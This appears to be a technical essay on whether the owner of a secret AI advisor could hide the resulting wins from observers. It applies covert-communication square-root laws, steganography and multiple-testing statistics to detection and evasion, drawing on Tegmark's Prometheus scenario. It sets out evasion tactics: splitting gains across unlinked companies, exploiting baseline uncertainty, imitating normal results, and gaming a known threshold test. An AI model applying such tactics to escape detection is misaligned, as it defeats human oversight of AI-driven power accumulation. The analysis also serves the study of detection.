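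As with the ventures, n independent uses of the channel leave n times as much evidence as one. This evidence, measured by relative entropy, is zero when there is no signal and can never be negative, so its graph against signal power is flat at zero power and then curves upward. For a weak signal of power P and noise of power σ², each use leaves about P²/(4σ⁴) nats of evidence. To keep the total fixed as n grows, the sender must reduce P in proportion to 1/√n. The number of bits a weak signal carries per use is proportional to its power, so n uses carry on the order of n × 1/√n = √n bits.

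To prove the other half of the theorem, Bash and colleagues gave the warden only a meter for average power. Random variation in the average shrinks as 1/√n, so a signal whose power shrinks more slowly than that eventually stands out. Likewise, an observer who knows the owner's baseline can enforce the square-root limit just by averaging the results, without understanding the advisor or having an AI.

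*Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) gives the exact constant. If the sender may leave δ nats of evidence, the longest message over a channel with normally distributed noise approaches √(nδ) nats, whatever the noise level. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.5, that is 22 nats, or 32 bits, about four letters of ordinary computer text. (The near match with the owner's 32 standard deviations is a coincidence of units.) If the channel instead carries 0s and 1s and sometimes flips them, the limit is highest when 8.3% of the digits flip, at 0.94 × √(nδ) nats. If flips are very rare, the sender can hide almost nothing, because any 1 among the 0s stands out.

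Bali, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Validation of Provably Covert Communication Using Software-Defined Radio*, tested the theorem using artificial noise and radios connected by cable. They ran 1,000 trials at each of eight durations, from half a second to about 5.6 seconds. The equipment could not produce arbitrarily weak pulses, so the sender used stronger ones at rare, secretly chosen moments, like an advisor that helps with 25 decisions in 1,000. When the sender respected the limit, the number of bits grew with the square root of the duration, and the warden's error rate stayed constant. When the sender transmitted at a constant rate, many more bits got through, but the best detector's error rate fell quickly as the duration increased. A detector that measured only total power performed poorly even against the constant-rate sender, although it succeeded in a separate run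 in which the sender transmitted more often.

A matching law holds in steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary data such as photographs. Ker found in *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* that the amount a sender can safely hide in a set of files grows only as the square root of the number of files. *The Square Root Law of Steganographic Capacity* (2008) applied the same idea to the size of a single image. Experiments with three real hiding methods and four detection methods agreed closely with the law, and Filler later proved it in a dissertation under very mild assumptions. According to Bash and colleagues, the radio and image laws both hold because relative entropy grows with the square of a small change.

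The law has exceptions. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) points out that in some models of steganography the hidden message can grow in proportion to n. According to *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a sender who knows the exact distribution of ordinary images can generate images that carry a message and still follow that distribution, so the warden has no statistical difference to find.

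### From messages to wins

The covert-communication theorem concerns bits and signal power, so it does not directly limit profits or victories. *Covert Online Decision Making* (2023) warns that definitions of secrecy made for messages do not always suit decisions, because an action may carry no information and serve only to test something unknown. The theorem's reasoning still applies, however. Evidence of a small improvement accumulates over independent results and grows with the square of the improvement, while the benefit grows in proportion to it.

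The closest published result to the owner's problem is about hiding a gain rather than a message. In *Fundamental Limits of Covert queueing under Busy-Period Observations*, Sahithi, Yardi and Ravi (2026) studied an operator who runs a server for one customer and secretly processes other people's jobs on it. The customer learns how many jobs the server completed in each busy period, a stretch of work without a pause. Sahithi and colleagues proved that over n busy periods the operator can hide on the order of √n extra jobs and no more. If the customer's jobs keep the server busy half the time, their formula gives about 77 hidden jobs over 1,000 busy periods at 0.5 nats, alongside 2,000 legitimate ones. Over 100,000 busy periods, it gives about 775 hidden jobs alongside 200,000 legitimate ones.

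The operator can hide at least as many jobs if the customer sees only how long each busy period lasted, because the durations contain no more evidence than the job counts. The number is still of order √n, but it can grow more slowly when each gain is conspicuous. Jiang, Nain and Towsley (2020), in *Covert Cycle Stealing in a Single FIFO Server*, analyzed an intruder who sometimes inserts a job when the server is idle. If the intruder's jobs take four times as long as normal ones, the number that can be hidden grows only as the fourth root of n, so over 10,000 busy periods the intruder could hide on the order of 10 jobs rather than 100.

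Messages are also easier to hide than wins. An owner who wants a gain has to move the average of the measurements, but a sender can use the shared secret to make the signal push them up as often as down, which leaves the average unchanged.

Wang and colleagues also identified channels on which the sender can mix signals so that the output looks exactly like silence, which lets the message grow in proportion to n. The owner cannot do the same with results the observer measures, because results with a higher average no longer follow the baseline distribution. But the owner could do it with benefits the observer does not measure. For example, a company could report ordinary profits for decades while the advisor filled its files with unpublished research, and a test of the profits would never detect the advisor's help.

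In other ways the owner has an easier task, because a profit, unlike a message, doesn't have to be decoded. The difference matters for short records. In *First- and Second-Order Bounds for Covert Communication Over AWGN Channels*, Yu, Ying and colleagues (2023) calculated a correction of order n^(1/4) to the message's length. If the recipient must decode correctly 99% of the time and faces the same noise as the warden, the correction would remove roughly 70% of the 22 nats in the earlier example.

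The shape of the noise also matters less to the owner. *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (Bouette, Luzzi and Wang, 2024) showed that a sender can hide nothing in noise that is spread evenly over a fixed range, because adding a signal would sometimes push the output outside that range, which noise alone never does. Instead of adding to a result, an advisor can make the better results within the normal range a little more likely, and the hidden gain then still grows as √n.

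### What the limit assumes

The derivation assumes independent decisions, a known baseline, an observer who sees every result, and gains that add up.

Results are often not independent, because one recession or change in fashion affects many ventures at once. If the correlation between any two of 1,000 results is just 0.01, the standard deviation of their total rises from 32 to about 105, and the hidden gain at z = 1 rises with it. This shared luck does not average out as the record grows, so the owner can hide an improvement of about 0.1 standard deviations per decision however long the record gets. An observer can remove most of this effect by comparing the owner with competitors who went through the same recession. The comparison also helps establish the baseline, which matters because doubt about the baseline can similarly let the owner hide a larger gain.

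The owner can hide a larger gain if the observer sees only some of the results. If the observer sees 100 of the 1,000 results, chosen at random, the owner can hide 100 standard deviations instead of 32. An owner who knew in advance which results would stay private could use the advisor without restraint on those. Bali and colleagues describe a similar effect in radio, where a sender can hide a longer message from a warden who doesn't know when or on which frequency to listen, though the message's length still grows as √n.

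### Gains that compound

An investor who reinvests earns returns on earlier returns, so gains multiply instead of adding. The logarithms of each period's growth do add, and the observer can test those, so the square-root limit applies to the logarithm of the owner's wealth.

Suppose daily growth has a standard deviation of 2%. Over 1,000 trading days, about four years, the hidden gain at z = 1 is 0.02 × 31.6 = 0.63 on the logarithmic scale, which multiplies the owner's money by about 1.9. Over 10,000 days, about 40 years, it multiplies the money by 7.4, but the advantage per year falls from about 17% to 5%. About one unaided investor in six would do at least as well by luck. An advisor that added a full standard deviation every day would multiply the money by nearly 500 million in the first four years, if the market could absorb the trades.

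The owner can exceed the square-root limit by more if early wins pay for resources that need no further advice. Suppose the advisor helps with only the first 100 of 1,000 decisions. At z = 1, it can hide a gain of 10 standard deviations. The owner spends that gain on a factory or a set of patents that improves each of the remaining 900 results by one standard deviation. The total gain is 910 standard deviations, compared with the 32 that the limit allows over 1,000 decisions.

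The later results add no evidence of an advisor, because an unaided owner who had been equally lucky in the first 100 decisions could have bought the same factory and had the same results afterward. Sahithi and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that durations give the customer no evidence that job counts lack, since the extra jobs affect the durations only through the number of jobs. Similarly, the advisor affects the owner's later results only through the early ones. A modest amount of early luck therefore explains the enormous z-score that an observer will get by comparing the later results with the owner's original baseline.

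More generally, let wᵢ be the final value of one standard deviation gained in decision i, including everything it later buys. The owner does best by improving each decision in proportion to wᵢ, and the hidden gain is

z × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

When every wᵢ is 1, the formula reduces to z√n. When a few early decisions matter much more than the rest, most of the gain comes from those, and the length of the record hardly matters. The square root in the formula is also the standard deviation that luck alone produces in the final outcome. So at z = 1 the owner can hide a gain of about one standard deviation of good luck, which is a great deal in any field where early luck can make someone rich for life.

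But few assets keep earning money without good decisions. Competitors copy products, patents expire, and a growing company needs more management. If the owner asks the advisor for help with each new problem, every answer uses up more of the same detection budget. In Tegmark's story, each doubling of the Omega Team's money depended on new work by Prometheus, so an observer with access to the accounts would have had new evidence each time. To get the full benefit of compounding, the owner has to stop using the advisor while it could still help, and run the business no better than others would with the same money.

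## Whether spreading wins over unconnected channels helps

The square-root limit applies to whatever results the observer tests together. An owner who divides 1,000 decisions among several channels therefore faces several small tests instead of one large one, as long as the observer doesn't know that the channels share an owner.

### Twenty-five companies

Suppose the owner runs 25 companies in unrelated fields and makes 40 decisions in each. The observer tests each company separately, and the owner keeps each one's expected z-score at 1. The hidden gain per company is then √40, or 6.3 standard deviations, for a total of 158 across all 25. If the owner made all 1,000 decisions in a single company, the hidden gain would be 32, so spreading them multiplies it by √25, or 5.

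If the observer learns which companies belong together, the same factor works against the owner. The total gain is 158, but luck moves the total of 1,000 results by only 32, so the pooled z-score is 5. The two error rates of the best test then sum to about 1.2%, compared with 62% for one company alone. Linking only m of the companies gives a z-score of √m, so nine are enough for a z-score of 3.

An observer who discovers the common owner after ten years can also pool all ten years of accounts, and by then the owner can no longer reduce the gains. The owner therefore has to judge at the outset whether the link will stay hidden for as long as the records exist. To stay safe even if the link is discovered, the owner must cut the improvement per decision from 0.158 standard deviations to 0.032, and 25 companies then hide no more than one would.

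At the other extreme, an owner with 1,000 companies that nobody could link to each other could make one decision in each and improve it by one standard deviation. Each company would have an expected z-score of 1, and the owner's total gain would be 1,000 standard deviations. The square-root limit constrains the owner only to the extent that the observer can combine the companies' results.

Researchers who look for hidden messages usually know which items belong to the same person. *Steganographer Identification* (2019), for example, surveys methods that pool the evidence from all of each person's images to find the one person among many who is hiding data in them. The owner of 25 companies is trying to hide that the companies have the same owner.

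The owner still runs some risk when an observer tests each company separately. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 9% chance of flagging each of the owner's 25 companies, and a 91% chance of flagging at least one. But an observer who screens 10,000 companies will flag about 100 unaided ones along with two or three of the owner's, so a flag alone is weak evidence. It may still lead the observer to look into who owns the company, which could expose the link between the owner's companies.

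### Watching every company at once

An observer who cannot link the companies can still test whether the 10,000 results include more good ones than luck would produce. The overall average is useless for this, because 25 companies with z-scores of 1 raise the pooled z-score by only 0.25. The single best result is not much more useful, because the best of 10,000 unaided companies will have a z-score of nearly 4 by luck, and a company with modest help will seldom beat it.

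The statisticians Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, worked out what an observer can do in this situation. In one of their examples, a listener suspects that someone is sending covert messages on a few radio frequencies. Those frequencies carry slightly more power than usual, but the listener doesn't know which ones, and they may change from one period to the next.

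In their model, an observer has one z-score for each of n channels. Without an advisor, all the z-scores come from a standard normal distribution. With one, n^(1−β) of the channels have an average z-score of √(2r ln n) instead of zero. A larger β makes the affected channels rarer, and a larger r makes the effect in each one stronger. The best possible test succeeds when r exceeds a threshold, the detection boundary:

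ρ(β) = β − 1/2, for 1/2 < β ≤ 3/4

ρ(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))², for 3/4 < β < 1

As n grows, the sum of the test's error rates tends to 0 if r is above the boundary and to 1, the same as blind guessing, if r is below it. When β is less than 1/2, more than √n channels are affected, and adding up all the results is enough to reveal them.

The table applies the formulas to 10,000 companies. The last column assumes 40 decisions in each affected company.

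| β | Affected companies | Average z-score at the boundary | Pooled z-score if the observer knows which companies | Total gain at the boundary (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40 | 1.36 | 8.6 | 342 |
| 0.65 | 25 | 1.66 | 8.3 | 264 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 2.15 | 6.8 | 136 |
| 0.85 | 4 | 2.63 | 5.2 | 66 |

The owner of 25 companies, each with a z-score of 1, is below the boundary. By this theory, the owner could raise the total gain from 158 to 264 before an observer who doesn't know which companies are linked had any reliable way to notice. An observer with a list of the companies would notice much earlier. For 40 companies at the boundary, that observer's z-score is 8.6, and the error rates sum to about two in 100,000. A list of names would therefore help the observer far more than a better statistical test.

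### Higher criticism

The best possible test requires the observer to know β and r in advance, which is unrealistic. Donoho and Jin's solution develops an idea that the statistician John Tukey taught in 1976 with a story. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed a z-score for the whole collection of tests, which is −0.43 in this example, and suggested treating a value of 2 or more as a sign of real effects.

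Tukey's version looks only at the 5% level. Donoho and Jin try every level and keep the most suspicious one. For each company, the observer calculates a p-value, the probability that an unaided company would do at least as well, and sorts these from smallest to largest. If p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest, the higher criticism statistic is the largest value, over the smaller p-values, of

√n × (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎ × (1 − p₍ᵢ₎)).

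Each term compares the fraction of companies that did at least this well with the fraction that luck would produce. Donoho and Jin proved that, for large n, this statistic detects the affected channels everywhere above the boundary without needing β or r as inputs. A test of the single best result matches it only when β is at least 3/4. When the effect is weak (r below 1/4), the most informative threshold is twice the average z-score of the affected channels. Few affected channels score that high, but an even smaller fraction of unaffected ones do.

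These results are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as n grows without limit, and 10,000 is small for that purpose. If the 40 affected companies have an average z-score of 1.36, an observer should count the companies scoring above 2.71. About 33 unaided companies, give or take six, would score that high by luck, and the owner's companies would add three or four, too few to notice. If the owner's companies averaged 2.5 instead, an observer counting those above 3 would expect about 13 by luck and find about 26, which would be easy to notice.

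The convergence can be extremely slow. Donoho and Jin calculated a case with r = 0.05 and β = 0.5, in which 1,000 of a million channels are affected. The expected score was 1.64, while luck alone tends to produce about 2.29. With ten billion channels and the same r and β, the expected score was still lower than the score from luck, at 2.29 against 2.50. A somewhat stronger effect can be detected with only a million channels. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) describes simulations in which 1,000 of a million channels had an average z-score of 2, and the statistic clearly separated those cases from pure luck.

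An observer who can choose where to look does better. *Distilled Sensing* (2010) analyzes a procedure that measures everything crudely, then repeatedly drops the least promising candidates and measures the rest with the effort that remains. This procedure can detect and locate much weaker effects than a single round of measurement with the same total effort.

Suppose the observer audits companies in rounds, each audit is as informative as 40 decisions, and the observer drops every company that scores below its baseline. Each round removes half of the remaining unaided companies but only about 9% of the owner's, whose z-scores average 1.36. After five rounds, about 310 unaided companies remain, along with 25 of the owner's 40. The owner's share of the list rises from 0.4% to 7.5%, with less than half as many audits as auditing every company five times would take.

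### AI-assisted writing in medical abstracts

Scientific writing provides a real case of AI use that is hard to see in any one document but obvious across a million. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) uses a method borrowed from studies of excess deaths during the COVID pandemic. The researchers took 15.1 million English-language abstracts from 2010 to 2024 and calculated how many contained each word in each year. For 26,657 words, they extended the trend of 2021 and 2022 to predict the frequency in 2024, then compared the prediction with the actual frequency.

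"Delves" appeared 28 times as often as predicted. The more common word "potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than predicted, which implies that language models had processed at least 5.2% of them. The new vocabulary that surged during the pandemic consisted almost entirely of words for subject matter, such as "remdesivir". In 2024, almost all the words that surged were style words, and Kobak and colleagues identified 379 of them.

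Combining words raised the estimate. A set of 291 rare style words gave a minimum of 13.6% of papers, and a set of ten common ones, including "crucial" and "notably", gave 13.4%. The two sets shared no words, so their agreement is reassuring. Their average, 13.5%, is at least 200,000 papers a year.

The word "potential" in a single abstract is almost no evidence of how its author wrote it. But with more than a million abstracts a year, the share containing a given word typically varies by chance by no more than 0.05 percentage points, so an excess of 5.2 points is about 100 standard deviations.

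*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) extended the method to the full text of 1.19 million papers and raised the minimum estimate of the share that were AI-assisted. Let q be the share of papers that contain a word, and p the share expected without AI assistance. Even if every AI-assisted paper contained the word, the assisted share would have to be at least (q − p)/(1 − p). In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%, which implies that at least 25% were AI-assisted.

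Adding marker words brings the minimum estimate closer to the true share of assisted papers, because nearly every assisted paper contains at least one. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that by December 2025, authors had used AI in 68% of abstracts and somewhere in 89% of full papers. In simulations where the true share was known, the method's estimates came within two percentage points of it.

Their figures also show how weak the evidence from one document can be. If 68% of abstracts are AI-assisted, about 58% of the assisted ones contain the word "these", compared with 33% of the others. Finding the word in an abstract therefore less than doubles the odds that it was AI-assisted.

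*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) cites a criticism of these estimates, that changes in vocabulary are not a calibrated measure of how common AI use is. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that people may have picked up words typical of the models, or begun to avoid them. But uncertainty about the exact share hardly affects the narrower conclusion that something changed abruptly after 2022.

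A secret advisor would be much harder to find this way. Huge numbers of authors used the same few public models, researchers knew when ChatGPT was released, and most authors weren't trying to hide their use from statistical analysis. The owner's companies might be only 0.4% of the total, and investigators wouldn't know when the advice began. Some authors may also have hidden their AI use with little effort. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native English speakers might use AI as often as others but be better at noticing and deleting its unnatural words.

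### What links channels in practice

An observer cannot find the owner's companies just by grouping the ones that did well. The best 40 of 10,000 unaided companies have a pooled z-score of almost 19, more than twice the 8.6 for the owner's companies at the boundary. The observer must choose the group by something other than its results, and then test it.

The observer can test many such groups and still have a reasonable chance of detecting the owner. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate groups, each made up of companies that share a director, a bank or a law firm. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1%, the observer must require a z-score of about 4.3 instead of 2.3. If the owner's 25 companies formed one of the groups, their expected z-score would be 5, and they would exceed the threshold 77% of the time. With a million candidate groups, that chance would fall to 27%. The number of groups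 could matter a great deal once AI can search for links between companies.

Money is the most obvious link between channels, because the owner eventually wants to use the gains. Tegmark's Omega Team depended on shell companies for this reason. If profits from one channel pay for a factory in another, investigators can trace the payment. Keeping the profits separate avoids this, but it leaves the owner with 25 modest fortunes instead of one large one and gives up much of the benefit of compounding.

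A US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case shows several kinds of link at once. The SEC's *Complaint* (2021) accuses Vladislav Kliushin and four other Russians of trading on company earnings reports that one of them had stolen before publication. It lists 20 brokerage accounts in several names, with brokers in Cyprus, Britain, Denmark and Portugal. The traders allegedly traded ahead of more than 500 earnings announcements and made at least $82.5 million. A federal court entered a final judgment against Kliushin in May 2025 (SEC, 2025).

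The statistical link in the complaint was the traders' choice of companies. Most of the companies filed their reports through one of two service firms, and the SEC put the probability of this happening by chance at less than one in a trillion. This test would have worked even if the trades had earned ordinary profits. The timing of the trades also supported the link, because the traders largely stopped trading in one service firm's clients after that firm secured its systems. Kliushin told the alleged hacker that one account was up 198%, then wrote, "They don't even ask why so anymore," so the profits themselves may have attracted less attention than one would expect.

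Small profits can also be detected. In another case, the SEC accused Polevikov, a quantitative analyst, of using his wife's account to trade ahead of his employers' large orders. The trades consistently earned small amounts, which added up to at least $8.5 million. SEC analysts found the scheme because the profitable trades kept coinciding with the employers' trades.

The advisor is a common cause of the wins in all the channels, even if its owner steals nothing and the channels have no hacked firm in common. If it notices a coming shortage and advises 25 companies to prepare, they will act at about the same time, and their results may rise and fall together.

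Donoho and Jin tested whether higher criticism could detect that kind of connection. They simulated 1,000 variables with 500 observations each and hid a correlated group among them. In one version, the group had 135 members, with a correlation of only 0.05 between any two. A correlation that small gives a single pair a z-score of about 1, but the group contains 9,045 pairs, and higher criticism reliably detected it. An owner could avoid this by never letting the advisor act on the same insight in two places, but the owner could then use many of the advisor's best ideas only once.

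The advisor may also solve problems in a recognizable style. Twenty-five companies in different fields might all begin to write contracts with the same unusual structure, even if a capable lawyer could have drafted any one of the contracts. The plausibility constraint doesn't prevent this, because it applies to one plan at a time. An advisor that knew of the problem could vary its style, but its plans would have to differ from each other the way plans by people who had never worked together would, in features that the observer might not choose to examine until years later.

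### Finding who is behind it

Detecting that someone has an advisor requires much less evidence than identifying who has it. In the theory of rare and weak effects, an observer can tell that some channels are affected, but not which ones, over a wide range of r and β. Picking them out with few mistakes requires r to exceed β. In the example with 40 affected companies out of 10,000, the affected companies would need an average z-score of 3.3 to be picked out, compared with 1.36 for detection.

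Suppose the observer in that example is certain that 40 of the companies have help and knows how strong it is. Even a company with a z-score of 3 has only about a one in twelve chance of being one of the 40. Likewise, Kobak and colleagues say that their method cannot identify which individual abstracts had AI help.

Identifying the people responsible usually requires a different kind of evidence. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to train their own models. Many of the requests looked harmless individually, but tens of thousands of variations on the same request from hundreds of coordinated accounts looked suspicious. In one campaign, shared payment methods and synchronized timing connected the accounts. One network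 mixed such requests with those of unrelated customers, which makes pooling evidence across accounts less effective.

These patterns showed that somebody was running a coordinated campaign. To find out who, Anthropic used IP addresses and other technical data attached to the requests. Some of this data matched the public profiles of senior staff at one developer. Other companies that had seen the same actors confirmed some of the findings. In the Kliushin case, according to the SEC, an IP address associated with Kliushin's company had been used to log in to some of the brokerage accounts more than 200 times and was also connected to the hacking. Investigators also had photographs and text messages.

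A rival who knows only that an advisor exists somewhere has nobody to copy, rob or attack, but does have a reason to start looking. If the rival identifies just one of the owner's companies, and that company's bank records or a talkative employee reveal the other 24, the rival can run the pooled test on results that the owner can no longer change.

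## What each side must know about normal results

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that everyone knows the baseline exactly. In practice, the observer has to estimate what the owner would achieve without help, and the advisor has to estimate what ordinary results look like before it can imitate them. In steganography, a sender who knows exactly what ordinary files look like can escape the square-root limit. According to *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (Ker, 2010), a sender who knows only roughly what ordinary files look like still faces the limit if the detector knows exactly.

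### An observer who is unsure of the baseline

Suppose the observer's estimate of the owner's unaided results is typically off by 0.05 standard deviations per decision. If the advisor improves every decision by 0.05, the owner just looks slightly more able than the observer had guessed. The total gain is 50 standard deviations over 1,000 decisions and 5,000 over 100,000. If the observer knew the baseline exactly, the square-root limit at z = 1 would cap those gains at 32 and 316.

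A longer record doesn't solve the observer's problem. It shows more and more precisely what the owner achieves, but not what the owner would have achieved alone. Luck averages out over many decisions, whereas an error in the baseline repeats in every one. If u is the typical size of that error, the hidden gain at z = 1 is

√(n + u²n²).

The first term under the root comes from luck and the second from uncertainty about the baseline. With u = 0.05, the second term is larger after 400 decisions, and from then on the hidden gain grows almost in proportion to n. The table gives this gain in standard deviations.

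| Decisions | Baseline known exactly | Baseline uncertain by 0.05 | Baseline uncertain by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 59 | 302 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 510 | 3,002 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 5,010 | 30,002 |

To estimate the baseline to within 0.05, an observer needs about 400 results that the owner, or people of the same ability, got without the advisor. Estimating it to within 0.01 takes 10,000. Stock trading produces that many results quickly, but nobody has 10,000 comparable corporate mergers to study.

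### What the radio results assume

Engineers found the same effect in covert communication. They call a sender's rate positive when the hidden message can grow in proportion to n instead of √n. Yan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels*, list several kinds of ignorance that make this possible, including a warden's uncertainty about the noise level or the channel's properties. Even a warden who knows the range in which the noise lies still lacks "a constant baseline of noise for comparison", as Bash, Goeckel and colleagues (2015) explain in *Hiding Information in Noise*.

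The early results overstated how much a sender could hide. Lee and colleagues, who proved one of them, assumed that the noise was at the level least favorable to the warden. He, Yan and colleagues (2016), in *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty*, averaged over all the levels the noise might have. Suppose the noise can be up to one decibel above or below its usual level, which is about 26% more or 21% less. By the worst-case method, a sender can safely use a signal 46% as strong as the usual noise. By the 2016 formula, the limit is 3.7% if the warden's error rates must sum to at least 0.9. A warden who set the alarm at the top of the noise range would catch a signal at the 46% limit every time.

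The owner's margin of 0.05 has the same weakness. At that improvement, the error rates of the best test sum to 0.62 over a very long record. An owner who wants them to sum to 0.9 is limited to about a quarter of the improvement. The gain still grows in proportion to n, but the improvement an owner can hide shrinks toward zero as the acceptable risk of detection does.

The positive-rate results also hold only if the warden has no chance to learn the noise level. *Covert Communication with Channel-State Information at the Transmitter* (2017) notes that several of them assume the noise level is random, unknown to the warden, and constant throughout the transmission. *Covert communications when the warden does not know the background noise power* (2016) gives the warden many periods to observe, only some of which may contain a transmission. This warden can often force the sender back to the square-root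 limit because, according to *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (Sobers, Bash and colleagues, 2016), the warden can measure the noise during quiet periods, even without knowing beforehand when the sender might transmit.

For an owner, the quiet period is the time before the advisor arrived. If the observer has 1,000 results from that time and the owner's ability hasn't changed, the owner can hide only about 45 standard deviations over the next 1,000 decisions. An observer might also create a quiet period, for example by asking the owner to decide on the spot in a meeting.

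Sobers and colleagues restored the positive rate by adding a jammer, a second transmitter that sends random noise and changes its power unpredictably from one period to the next. The jammer doesn't know whether the sender is transmitting. Its changing noise protects the sender because the warden, who knows how the jammer chooses its power, can't learn the current power from quiet periods. Lee and colleagues had considered only a warden who compares total power with a threshold, whereas Sobers and colleagues proved that the sender can stay hidden from any detector.

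Some industries have baselines like that, because technology and demand change too fast for last year's results to be much of a guide. But as with a recession, a comparison with competitors removes most of the changes that affect everyone, so only changes specific to the owner give the owner lasting protection.

Sobers and colleagues mention an easier case, in which the jammer knows when the sender transmits and reduces its own noise to compensate, so the warden notices no change. An owner could do something similar by dismissing expensive experts as the advisor takes over their work. Results would stay the same and the owner would save the salaries, but an observer with access to the payroll might wonder why results had not got worse without the experts.

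### A newcomer with no earlier record

When the owner is new to a field, the observer has no earlier results to compare with and knows only how much ability varies among newcomers. If ability varies by 0.3 standard deviations of a single result, the last column of the table applies, and the owner can hide a gain of about 300 standard deviations over 1,000 decisions, nearly ten times the square-root limit. An average newcomer with that much help looks like someone in the top sixth of the field. Because the help began with the first decision, the observer can't find a date on which the results suddenly improved. Gains from early decisions also have the longest time to compound.

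This is probably the best case for the argument, but it has a limit. If the advisor improved every decision by 0.9 instead of 0.3, an average newcomer would eventually look like the best of about 740. Such people exist, so the results alone would not prove anything, but an observer would have reason to ask the newcomer's former teachers and employers whether they had noticed this talent. Their answers would narrow the range of abilities the observer considers plausible, so the owner could hide less.

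### Perfect imitation

An observer who knows the baseline well can look for any departure from it, not only a higher average. The advisor would therefore ideally make the rest of the record (how much results vary, the order they come in, and the kinds of plans that produce them) exactly match that of an unaided owner.

The computer scientist Christian Cachin defined this aim mathematically in 1998, starting from a puzzle about two prisoners who plan an escape through messages that a warden reads. The fuller version, *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000), measures security by the KL divergence between ordinary messages and messages that contain a secret. A system is "ε-secure" if the divergence is at most ε. If it is zero, the system is perfectly secure, and the warden can do no better than guess whether a message contains a secret.

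Perfect security is easy when ordinary messages are strings of random bits. The sender combines the secret with a random key of the same length, shared only with the recipient, and the result is another string of random bits. Cachin adds that no warden would let prisoners send each other random bits. The mathematics is sound, but the protection it gives depends on how accurately the model describes real messages.

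Later researchers designed systems for less artificial cases. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, Wang and Moulin (2007) required messages containing a secret to have exactly the same probability distribution as ordinary ones. Earlier systems that did this could carry only a vanishing amount of information per symbol. According to Bash and colleagues, a sender who has a complete statistical model of ordinary data and shares a long enough key with the recipient can hide a message whose length grows in proportion to n, the number of symbols sent.

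Cachin's definition provides the best theoretical support for the argument that an advisor could be undetectable. Processing data can never increase the KL divergence, so a record with very little divergence is safe from every test that uses only that record, including tests that nobody has invented yet. The advisor therefore needs to know the ordinary distribution of everything the observer records, but not which test the observer will choose.

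Even then, the detection budget must cover both a higher average in the results the observer measures and any evidence left by mistakes in the imitation.

### The cost of a small error

Suppose the imitation is off by 0.01 nats per decision. After 1,000 independent decisions, the record contains 10 nats of evidence, which typically means a likelihood ratio of about 22,000. An observer who started with odds of 1 to 1,000 that an advisor was involved would now put them at about 22 to 1. A budget of 0.5 nats runs out after 50 decisions, even if the owner has gained nothing. Cachin applies Stein's lemma, a standard theorem that says the best test's chance of a miss falls exponentially with the number of decisions.

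An error of 0.01 nats is small. An advisor would make one that large if it got the average exactly right but let the results vary about 10% too little. It could also match the distribution of individual results but overlook their order. In many businesses, a good month tends to follow a good month. If the normal correlation between successive results is 0.14 and the advisor makes them independent, the error is again about 0.01 nats per decision. In *Provably Secure Steganography with Imperfect Sampling*, Lysyanskaya and Meyerovich study messages in which each part depends on what came before, and warn that a sender who knows too little about the earlier parts can suffer "catastrophic results". They add that real systems often fail because their designers assumed they could obtain ordinary messages more freely than they can.

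Standard statistical theory gives a rough idea of how much data the advisor would need. If it estimates k features of normal results from N past examples and then imitates them over n decisions, its estimation errors leave about

k × n / (2N)

nats on average. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 decisions, one feature, such as the amount of variation, uses up 0.5 nats. Twenty features use up 10. To bring those 20 features down to 0.5 nats, the advisor would need 20,000 examples of normal results.

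The observer has to know the same features to notice the mistakes. After 1,000 decisions, the 10% error would have a z-score of about 4.5 for an observer who knew the normal variation exactly, but 3.2 for one who had estimated it from 1,000 examples. An advisor with much more data than any observer can therefore make some mistakes undetected, because no observer knows the baseline well enough.

More data can also help the side that is hiding. Bash and colleagues cite a result by Craver and Yu in which a growing supply of ordinary files lets the sender improve its model quickly enough to escape the square-root limit. The method works because the sender replaces part of each file, whereas a radio sender can only add a signal to existing noise. An advisor replaces the owner's plans, so in this respect the owner is in the better position.

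### What the advisor could not learn from data

Much of what the advisor needs is public or easy to buy, including company accounts, market prices, court records and examples of people's plans. It could read every published paper on fraud detection. It would have more trouble learning what is in observers' private files.

In Cachin's model, outside events such as the news or the weather can change what counts as an ordinary message, and everyone knows about these events. The advisor may be worse off, because an observer could learn about events that the advisor doesn't know about. For example, a supplier might keep a private log of late deliveries. The owner's annual results look normal, but an observer who obtains the log finds that the owner did just as well in weeks with late deliveries as in other weeks. The advisor imitated normal results correctly on average, but not in the weeks when,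 unknown to it, deliveries were late.

When the imitation is imperfect, it also helps the advisor to know which test the observer runs. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026) shows that if the warden uses a threshold detector and the sender knows the threshold, the sender can achieve a positive rate at any power level. In a business setting, suppose an observer counts only how many of the owner's 1,000 results are above the baseline. The advisor leaves the count unchanged and adds half a standard deviation to every result that was already above. The owner gains 250 standard deviations, and the observer detects nothing. A second observer who averages the results would detect the change, with a z-score of 7.9.

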